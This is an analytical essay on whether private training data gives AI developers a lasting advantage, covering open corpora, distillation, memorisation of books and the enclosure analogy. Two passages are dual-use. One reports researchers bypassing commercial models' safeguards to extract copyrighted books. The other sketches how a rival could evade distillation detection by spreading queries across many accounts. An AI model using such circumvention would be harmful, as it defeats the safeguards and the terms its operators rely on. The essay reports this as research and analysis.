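The estimate also doesn't show that anyone has exclusive access. Most of the text came from the open web, where a rival can collect it again for almost nothing. Even when text is walled off, a rival only needs a copy, which can cost much less than paying someone to write a replacement. A novel that would cost $150 to write at Kandpal and Raffel's rates may cost $15 second-hand. The replacement cost matters only when no other copy is for sale and the owner won't share, as with a company's own records or a manuscript that exists in one archive.

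Kandpal and Raffel's proposal could widen the gap between companies. They note that if developers had to pay authors at these rates, only the wealthiest companies could afford to train a leading model.

### Where a private corpus matters most

A private corpus adds the most knowledge when it makes up a large share of everything written on a subject or in a language, and when the open web does not repeat its contents. Neither condition holds for general knowledge in English, so exclusive access to bestsellers or a national news archive would probably do little for a company's model beyond improving its prose and its handling of long documents.

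The best experimental evidence that extra data adds knowledge comes from medicine, although the gains were only about two percentage points in a small model. The same reasoning applies to engineering, law and local history wherever the detailed accounts are in print or behind a paywall and few people discuss them online, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment for those fields. In science, a paywall may matter less than it seems to, because abstracts, free preprints and later papers repeat many of the main findings. They are less likely to repeat measurements in tables and accounts of failed methods.

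The language of the extra data probably matters more than its subject. Norwegian has about five million speakers, but they are rich, well educated and online, and their national library has scanned nearly everything. Even so, copyrighted books and newspapers increased the base corpus's word count by about two-thirds. Languages with many speakers and few websites could gain more from their printed books, if enough of them exist and someone has scanned them. But the gain may be small for some models, since the Mistral model, which had already learned a great deal, mostly in English, gained very little from the Norwegian collection on the tests the researchers used.

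Those tests could not measure whether the model had learned what only the Norwegian books contain, such as the history of a fishing village or the methods of a local boatbuilder. A private library should help most with specialised subjects in small languages, because neither English sources nor the local web can supply the missing information. Developers also have the fewest tests for these subjects, and the fewest customers to tell them what their models are missing.

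## Can rivals get round the walls, or does the leaders' advantage grow?

A developer without a private library can still build a good model. It can train on openly licensed text, which anyone can collect, use better methods to get more out of that text, and train on the answers of a model whose maker had a private library. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best commercial one. But the leaders receive new data from their users every day. Some competition researchers fear that this data will improve the leaders' products, attract more users and widen their lead.

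### Models built from open text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested how good a model a developer can train using only public-domain text and text whose owners have licensed it for any use. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and computer code. They left out sources with doubtful licences and anything written by a language model. They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, on one trillion and two trillion tokens respectively.

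The first Comma model beat 2023 models of the same size, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. Those models were trained on the same amount of text, but theirs was unlicensed. Comma did well on exam questions and code but badly on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport seem to be the best training text for this, and few of them carry an open licence. The text missing from open collections is therefore closer to what Reddit sells than to what a research library holds.

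Open text is also in short supply. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Alibaba trained a model of similar size, Qwen3 8B, on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat both Comma models on most tests. The openly licensed YouTube videos in the collection contain 470,000 hours of speech, and people upload that many hours of video to YouTube in about 16 hours.

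Common Corpus, another open collection, is almost as large but covers more languages and has much less English. In a trial with smaller models, Kandpal and colleagues found that training on their own text gave better results on every test than training on Common Corpus. But the tests were in English, so they show little about how useful Common Corpus could be for training a French model.

The newest fully open models use a wider range of text. Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich and EPFL built the Apertus models, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). They trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, then continued training it on text, images and sound to make the second. They publish the weights, code and training data. The scores below compare models of about the same size before post-training.

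| Model | Public corpus? | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Yes | 43.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 42.6 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Marin 8B | Yes | 42.9 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 42.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No | 60.1 | 71.9 | 48.3 |

The three models with public corpora match Llama 3.1 on tests of factual knowledge, even though Meta, unlike their developers, had a pirate library to train on. But these tests mostly cover common subjects, where private books add least, and the small Llama model seems to have learned little from books.

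Qwen3.5 is about 17 points ahead of all of them. Alibaba may have used better text, trained for longer, or included more material that resembles exam questions. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because the corpus is secret. The gap is no smaller among larger models. Apertus with 70 billion weights scores 47.3 on factual knowledge, while a Qwen model with only 27 billion scores 67.7.

Nobody can make the same comparison with Claude or GPT, because their developers do not publish the size of their models. Most open-weight models are also poor evidence that open text is enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data for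 its Nemotron models. A strong open-weight model therefore shows that a rival could assemble a good corpus, which may itself be closed to others.

### Better methods and synthetic data

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that companies usually keep secret. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his conclusion that better algorithms have been the main reason models have improved in recent years. If he is right, a rival with good researchers could make up for having less training data.

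However, "algorithms" can include work on data. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts better data quality as part of software progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power, compared with 3.7-fold for changing the recipe.

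All of these corpora were public. The gain came from copying more of the web and filtering it better, so a rival could achieve it without private text. The leaders' best filters may well be secret, but a rival can develop its own by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. Patel and Han warn that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

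Some progress hardly depends on pre-training, the first stage of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, predicted text equally well after pre-training, each with a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 127 and 149.

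The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much this training mattered for open-weight models. Among those that predicted text equally well, scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

These gains depend on another kind of private material, and a bigger library would not have produced them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, each with tasks and a way to score them. A rival has to build or buy its own, which takes money and skill, but the tasks are not unique in the way a manuscript is.

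OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), puts more weight on text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The leaders have lately been improving fast at this prediction too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, and the curve does not show whether data, chips or methods were responsible. The models' general ability did not speed up nearly as much.

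Synthetic data, which a model writes for training, works best where a computer can check it. It can replace practice material such as algebra problems, because a model can write a million of them with solutions and a program can discard the wrong ones. But it cannot replace missing records. For example, a model cannot supply the name of the engineer who designed a Dutch pumping station if that name was in neither its corpus nor the documents it is rewriting.

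Radsch doubts that synthetic data will help newcomers much, because generating good synthetic text takes a good model, and good models have so far needed other kinds of data. This matters less if a newcomer can download a model only a few months behind the best and the licence allows using it to generate training text. Patel and Han note that AI companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but did not test how far it can extend a corpus.

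### Distillation as a leak

Distillation lets a rival learn from a corpus it has never seen. Suppose one company has the only scan of a drainage handbook, and its model learns from the book that a certain pump fails in frost. A rival asks the model why such pumps stop in winter and trains its own model on the answer, so that the rival's model now contains the fact too.

The method works best if the rival can see the probabilities behind each word. With q for the stronger model's probabilities and p for those of the model in training, the quantity to reduce for each token is

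loss = −[q(y₁) log p(y₁) + q(y₂) log p(y₂) + …]

where y₁, y₂ and so on are all the tokens that might come next. An ordinary text reveals only that the next word was "frost". The probabilities might also reveal that "ice" was nearly as good and "rust" was possible. A company can hide them and sell only the text of the answers, and the rival then trains on those answers as it would on any other corpus.

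This is cheap. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens for questions to Claude Fable 5 and $50 per million tokens for answers, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026). At those prices, ten million questions of 100 tokens each, with answers of 500 tokens, would cost $260,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model.

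Those answers would come to five billion tokens, one three-thousandth of Llama 3's training corpus. A model can learn a lot from them about how to work through a problem or lay out a program, because the same habits recur in millions of answers. But the answers will include a rare fact only if somebody asks for it, and a rival that has never heard of the drainage handbook does not know what to ask. Distillation therefore passes on common skills much better than the specialised knowledge that a private library is most useful for.

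A company can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but it can enforce them only against customers it can identify. It can also look for suspicious patterns of use and block the accounts involved. But a careful rival could spread ten million questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, or 100 questions a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might ask. Stricter limits would make distillation slower and more expensive, but they would annoy paying customers.

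Keeping a model private is the surest defence, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. In late 2026 Anthropic was using three unreleased models internally. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's index of ability, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. But a company that never releases its best model gives up the revenue from it, so this defence usually does little more than delay rivals.

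Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, treats the cost and effectiveness of distillation as unresolved, and so does not say how long private data will protect the leaders. That probably varies by subject. Rivals may copy a lead in programming within months of a model's release, while a lead in the history of Norwegian fishing villages could last for years because nobody is trying to copy it.

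### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He counted back from the date a model's weights became public to the first day a commercial model had an equal or better score on one index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
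| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's estimate that the average gap is about four months. Mozilla's own calculation, based on the length of tasks models can complete, gives 4.4 months.

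Raschka's figures show no clear trend, and five releases would be too few to establish one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the period when it was written. When the leaders answer nearly everything correctly, the others appear to catch up merely because the test has no harder questions. Raschka chose an index meant for comparisons over time, which should reduce this problem. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

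Even an exact figure would not show how much of the gap comes from data, because the leaders also have more chips and often more researchers. A rival with the same corpus but less computing power would still take longer to match their performance, since it would have to wait for methods that need less computing power.

How long a rival would wait to match a leader's model depends on how quickly methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the American research institute MIRI, estimates that the computing needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate was a factor of about three. At a factor of 16, the computing needed falls to about 40 percent of the original in four months, so a rival with 40 percent of the leader's computing would be four months behind even if both had the same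 text. At a factor of three, a rival four months behind would have about 70 percent of the leader's computing.

The higher figures may be exaggerated. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argues that they depend mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Either way, a gap of three or four months is about what one would expect from a moderate shortage of chips, so private data is not needed to explain it.

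The short gap is still good evidence that private training data does not give the leaders an overwhelming advantage in general ability. It is much weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because the tests behind these scores mostly cover reasoning, coding and science.

### When a lead feeds itself

The leaders' advantage could grow if more users give a company more data, the data improves its model, and the better model attracts more users. Each step is plausible, but the lead can still stop growing.

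Suppose that 1 percent more data makes a model *a* percent better, and that a model that is 1 percent better attracts *b* percent more users. If data grows in proportion to users, each increase in users leads to another that is *a* × *b* times as large. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 2, this multiplier is 0.6. A company that gains 10 percent more users then gains another 6 percent in the next round, then 3.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 25 percent (10 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). If *b* is 4 instead, the multiplier is 1.2, and the increases grow each round, from 10 percent to 12, 14.4 and then 17.3 percent.

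The loop therefore keeps growing only if the multiplier is above one, and diminishing returns tend to lower it. If a falls from 0.3 to 0.2 as data accumulate, the second company's multiplier drops from 1.2 to 0.8 and its growth starts to fade. In the scaling formula for text, a is about 0.3 for the data part of the error. If user data behaved the same way, each 1 percent cut in error would have to bring in more than 3.3 percent more users to keep the loop growing. Sustaining that growth would also get harder, because the data part becomes a smaller share of the total error.

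But user data may not behave like ordinary text, because it shows where a model fails. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of user data at the Chinese company Tencent, with a program that suggests code while a programmer types. When a programmer rejected or changed a suggestion, the system recorded the code the programmer finally left in place and trained the model to suggest that code instead.

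With 50,000 such examples, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months, a large effect for so few examples. Acceptance among users outside Tencent rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent, so the model had learned more than the habits of the company's own staff. In a separate test on the programming language Python, results kept improving as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, apart from some irregular points.

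Dong and colleagues conclude that companies with many users will have a self-reinforcing "moat", in which user data improves the model and the better model attracts more users. Their results support the first step, but they did not measure the second. The programmers in the main trial worked at Tencent, so the trial is poor evidence about how customers choose between products.

The small number of examples also helps newcomers. The program had more than 10,000 daily users, who each triggered 273 requests a day on average, so 50,000 examples equal less than 2 percent of one day's requests. If one request in a hundred gave a usable example, a start-up with 500 equally active users would collect 50,000 in 37 days. The system improved over five months without a larger dataset, because the engineers kept the size fixed and got better at selecting and cleaning the data. Tencent had also built the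 system on an open-weight model from another company, DeepSeek.

A larger company would still have more examples of rare problems, which could matter a lot in a field where each customer's difficulties are different. Tencent's test ended too early to show where the gains stop.

### Several products, one lead

Radsch thinks the main danger is that a company can use data from one product to improve another. Google can use search queries to improve a language model, put the model's answers on the search page, and learn from what people do next. By the end of 2025, more than 60 percent of Google searches showed an AI summary by default. A start-up with an equally good chatbot would have data only from that chatbot.

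Some of the advantages she describes do not depend on a better model. Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over what their AI systems produce. A small developer cannot afford to make that promise, so a cautious customer may choose the larger company, which then also gets the customer's usage data where the contract allows it. The loop can therefore also grow because of legal protection rather than data.

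Other researchers expect the loops to be weaker, because people can use several chatbots at once, many datasets have substitutes, and additional data brings diminishing benefits. Radsch accepts that the outcome varies, but reports that dominance is more likely when a product learns both from all its users together and from each user separately. A chatbot that trains on everyone's conversations and remembers what each person has told it would do both. Learning from each user separately may matter more for competition, because a customer who switches to another chatbot has to start again.

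Taboga looked at share prices for evidence of what protects AI companies. Within days of Moonshot announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35 percent and 17 percent respectively. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have many other products and customers, fell by about 1 percent. Taboga infers that a company is safer if it owns things that a free model can't replace, such as customer relationships and usage records. The price changes fit his argument, but other news also affected prices on those days, and the value of data can't be separated from the value of a large sales force using share prices alone.

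Measured in days, open-weight models have not fallen further behind since 2024, as they should have if user data had already produced a runaway lead in general ability. A lag of three months can hide a growing difference in ability, since a fast-moving leader improves more in that time. Alibaba, Moonshot and Amazon also have users of their own. Still, the leaders have had huge numbers of users for several years, and the best open-weight model was no further behind in November 2026 than Llama was in July 2024.

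### A web that is closing to crawlers

The leaders also benefit from having started early. Websites began to block AI crawlers in much larger numbers in mid-2023, as Kandpal and colleagues note. Cloudflare's default blocking has since closed more of the web to them. A company that copied those sites in 2022 still has pages that a newcomer's crawler is now blocked from collecting.

Part of the old web remains available from sources such as Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes snapshots of billions of pages. Kandpal and colleagues used 52 of these snapshots. A newcomer can train on a snapshot from before the blocking began if it is willing to ignore what site owners have asked for since. The Apertus team honoured the owners' wishes by checking which sites now refuse crawlers and removing their pages from older snapshots too. Developers who do this end up with less text than those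 who copied the pages before they were blocked.

Open collections also shrink for legal reasons. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) lists two cases. The books in RedPajama, a large public corpus, are no longer available because of reported copyright infringement. In February 2025, the Finnish news agency's archive ended its licence for full texts. A developer that downloaded RedPajama's books before they were removed may still have a copy, but a newcomer cannot get them from the same place.

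Copies of the web lose some of their value with age. A copy from 2022 contains nothing about a medicine that doctors first used in 2025, so its owner needs new pages as much as a newcomer does. Most AI companies face the same blocks on new pages, but Google is an exception because site owners who depend on its search engine let its crawlers in. Radsch reports that Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers after its deal with Google, and that for a time only Google's search engine could index the site.

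## If anyone can question the model, what knowledge is out of reach?

More than a billion people use AI models, and hardly any of them would read a monograph on Dutch drainage. If a company scans such a book and trains a model on it, anyone with an internet connection can ask about its contents without reading Dutch, living near a research library or knowing that the book exists. Seen this way, training makes knowledge available to more people.

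The objection that anyone can question the model is largely right for common knowledge. A model can explain how a pump works whichever books it learned from, and a reader can check the explanation against many other sources. When the knowledge is rare, the reader may have no other source to check the model's answer against.

### How much of a book a model can give back

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models to see how much of 200 books they could reproduce. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if the chance was at least one in 1,000. This test is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would produce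 the whole passage only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). For text outside the model's training data, the chance is practically zero.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 2 percent of most of the books but more than 10 percent of many others, and it had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. But no model could reproduce even 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

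Commercial models also have safeguards meant to stop them from reproducing the text of books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* and bypassed the safeguards where necessary.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
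| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 books, but they claim that specially retrained models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that some of the long matching passages are genuine but disputes the 85 to 90 percent figure because it counts matches of only five words, which a good model can produce by chance. Researchers normally require about 37 words.

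Popularity explains much of why models can reproduce more of some books than others. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduce more of a book the more popular it is, probably because popular books appear many times in the training data. So the books a model can reproduce are mostly ones that any bookshop sells. An obscure monograph is among the least likely to be reproduced, and a reader who did get a page of it would need the original to check that the model hadn't made any of it up.

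### Stored facts and invented sources

Most people want facts from a model, not whole pages. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply a fact when given the passage leading up to it, then asked about the same fact in ordinary questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The leading models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A rare fact can therefore be in the weights but hard to retrieve, unless the user already has the passage that surrounds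 it.

Even these facts were not very rare, since all were on Wikipedia. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for harder ones on web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. They wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, failed completely on only 2.4 percent of the questions, which supports the view that models make obscure knowledge easier to reach. But it gave both documented answers on only 52.4 percent. On most of the others it gave just one answer, so a user would not learn that sources disagree.

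A reference would let the user check a model's answer, but models often invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of invented references ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent, depending on the model. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3 percent of responses were invented references and only 31.8 percent were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest, partly because it answered only about half the time. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models invented between 11.4 and 56.8 percent of their academic references. A model that can search the web should do better, but only for sources that are online.

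### One engineer in one monograph

In the earlier example of the Dutch pumping station, suppose the engineer's name appears in only one monograph, published in 1983 and long out of print. A company scans the book, and the name enters its corpus once.

The model may well get the name wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that no pattern can help to predict, such as people's birthdays. It shows that if, say, 20 percent of these facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20 percent of them wrong. Post-training can teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, which is better than giving a false name but still leaves the reader without the right one.

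What people can learn from a model also depends on the language they ask in. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted them into the training text of two-language models up to 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much a mention in one language helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of how much a mention in the question's own language helped. The figure was 0.9 percent in a small English–Arabic model and 5.9 percent in a model with 7 billion weights. In the larger model, 100 mentions in the other language helped about as much as six in the language of the question.

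Gaber and colleagues attribute much of the problem to languages having separate tokens. The barrier is probably lower between Dutch and English, which share an alphabet and many word parts. The leading commercial models are also far larger than the ones in this experiment. Still, someone looking for the engineer should ask in Dutch.

What the reader can find out then depends on whether a library still has the book.

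| Question | With only the model | With the model and a library copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the station? | A name that may be wrong | The name as the author printed it |
| How did the author know? | Perhaps an invented reference | Footnotes that may lead to an archive |
| Was the author sure? | The model may drop a "probably" | The exact wording |
| What else is in the book? | Answers to whatever the reader thinks to ask | Drawings, tables and an index |

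Asking the model several times is a partial check. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Different answers show that the model is guessing, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. If a model answers 100 such questions and gets 60 right, a reader needs the books to find and correct the other 40.

If a library has a copy of a book, the model may help readers by leading them to it when they had never heard of it. A library will often have one even when a company has cut up the last copy for sale because, as Anthropic's staff noted, libraries hold most of the books that dealers cannot supply. If no library had the book, the company could show readers the relevant page from its scan, but that would be a legal risk after the *Bartz* ruling.

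### Searching everything at once

Some questions are about a whole collection. A historian might want to know which of 10,000 old engineering books mention women engineers. Whoever holds the texts can search them in minutes, while a user of the model would have to ask about each book. Suppose 200 of the books mention women engineers and the model is right about any given book 90 percent of the time. It would correctly identify 180 of the 200 but wrongly include 980 of the other 9,800, so about five in six of the books on the historian's list would not mention women engineers.

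Outsiders can search HathiTrust's scans for a word, but they can't search the books that Anthropic scanned or see which subjects or languages are missing from that collection. In a foreword to Open Future's study, Wilma van Wezenbeek, who heads the Dutch national library, argues that libraries should help decide what AI systems make visible and how they attribute it.

### Access that a company can change

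A library's copy of a 1983 book still has its original text, but a company can replace a model, raise its price or filter its answers at any time. In September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic what they had extracted, and by 29 November the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models were no longer available in Claude's user interface. Nothing shows that Anthropic withdrew them for that reason, and companies often retire old models. But a scholar who had quoted one of those models could no longer ask it the same question in the app.

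Open-weight models are a good protection against losing access, because nobody can take a file away from people who have already downloaded it. They also limit what companies can charge. If a company raised the price of explaining how pumps work, its customers could move to a free model that explains pumps just as well. This limit on prices doesn't apply to facts found only in the company's own corpus, although few customers would pay much for a fact like the name of a pumping-station engineer.

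### AlphaFold and its closed successor

Outsiders can at least question a public model, but not one that a company uses only internally. A company can withhold a model in this way even when the most important training data are free to everyone.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it largely on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive where scientists deposit structures they have determined by experiment. DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in detail in journal articles and let other researchers use it. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold's free database of predictions, according to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind.

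AlphaFold 3, which the two companies announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules. It covers nearly all the types of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, according to Scimex's *Google AI Alphafold 3 could supercharge biological research and drug discovery*. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* says scientists could use most of its abilities for free.

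In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, and kept it private. In the company's own tests, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a protein binds to another molecule in the hardest cases. The 27-page technical report revealed little about how to build such a system. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, said "We know nothing of the details" in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*.

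Nobody outside Isomorphic can say how much private data contributed. The company uses public and synthetic data, and also tries to license data. Diego del Alamo, a biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had worked hard to get other companies' unpublished protein structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an open-source competitor called Boltz-2, doubts that such data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. Corso has an interest in being right, but his team's results are some evidence for his view.

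On one test with antibodies, IsoDDE produced highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. By those figures, AlphaFold 3 did so more than eight times as often as Boltz-2, even though Scientific American reports that systems modelled on AlphaFold 3 have come close to matching it. Isomorphic chose the test, but an open system can still be nearly level overall and far behind on a task that matters a great deal for making medicines.

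Isomorphic removed nothing from the Protein Data Bank, and anyone can still train on it. Other laboratories lack the IsoDDE system, the method behind it and its predictions. If Isomorphic patents a drug, the patent will reveal the molecule, but the company can keep its failed candidates secret, and other laboratories may waste years on them. Isomorphic is unlikely to open the system soon, since in November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, partly to expand what it calls its "proprietary" engine. More public data would help competitors such as Boltz, but it would not show them how IsoDDE works.

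### When secrecy protects the public

Biology also provides the best argument for keeping some data closed. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists this among the year's main developments. Data on what makes a virus more contagious could help a model give such assistance. Few people need such data, misuse could do enormous harm, and nobody can recall a dataset or model weights after the public has downloaded them.

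Secrecy here could also hinder people who design vaccines, because they may need the same data. A laboratory could deal with this by giving vetted researchers access. It is harder to stop a company from calling data dangerous just to keep them from competitors.

How a company uses dangerous data in its own models is one sign of why it keeps that data private. If it trains a public model on the data and hides only the original files, users may still get the dangerous parts from the model. A company that is serious about the danger has to leave the data out of its public models or restrict who can use them, and either choice means giving up some of the data's benefit. A company that keeps novels and newspaper archives private while selling answers based on them is protecting its business rather than the public.

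### Data and the concentration of power

A company with far better AI than anyone else's could gain political power as well as profit. It could run a million copies of a capable model, giving it a larger workforce than most governments have. Chips matter more than books for this, because losing half its chips would halve that workforce, while losing half its private library would barely reduce it.

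Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that concentrating such power in a few companies goes against democratic principles. They give the most weight to the enormous computing power that training requires, and also mention the growing scarcity of good training data and the competition for skilled staff. But data can be scarce for every company without any one of them having exclusive access to it. Their remedy is software that sends each question to whichever of thousands of specialised models would answer it best, and it doesn't involve sharing data. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which builds such software.

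The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has no chapter devoted to concentration of power, although an Indian minister names it in a foreword as one of AI's wider effects. The chapters on risks to society as a whole cover jobs and human autonomy. Exclusive corpora are not a main topic of the report.

If private data do help a company gain this kind of power, records of people at work are likely to matter more than old books. For example, a log of how thousands of programmers fixed their mistakes can help a company build an AI that replaces programmers.

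## How far does the comparison with the enclosure of common land hold?

Critics who fear that AI companies are restricting access to knowledge often call this "enclosure", after the process that turned England's shared fields and pastures into private farms. They mostly mean the word as an accusation, because many people regard English enclosure as large-scale theft. Whether the comparison fits AI depends on what English villagers lost and whether anyone loses something similar when a company copies a book.

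### How Parliament ended common rights

In the 1790s, farmers at Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire owned strips of land scattered across three large open fields. The parish also had meadows, a marsh, and pastures for cows and horses. Local people in such parishes had common rights to use land they did not own. They could graze animals on the fields after the harvest, cut turf for fuel, and dig clay, sand and stone for building. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, compare maps of Barton from before and after enclosure. On the later map, the common land has disappeared and compact farms have replaced the strips. Three families then owned 63 percent of the parish.

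Villagers could enclose land by private agreement, but enclosing a whole parish that way required every landowner to agree. An Act of Parliament removed the need for unanimous consent. Supporters drafted a bill and posted their petition on the church door for three Sundays in summer. They also sent Parliament a list of the landowners, with the value of each one's land and whether they consented. If Parliament passed the bill, commissioners surveyed the parish, heard people's claims and divided up the land.

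The owners of three-quarters of the land by value could petition for an enclosure Act even if everyone else objected, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*. If one landowner held 60 percent of a parish's land by value, two others held 10 percent each, and forty smallholders shared the rest, the three largest owners could overrule the other forty. Villagers who used the common but owned no land were not counted.

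The commissioners did not compensate every right, and some were much easier to prove than others. Heldring and colleagues cite an average enclosure cost of at least £12 an acre, or £240 for a 20-acre farm, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, so some smallholders probably had to sell. According to a summary of the research for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in unenclosed ones.

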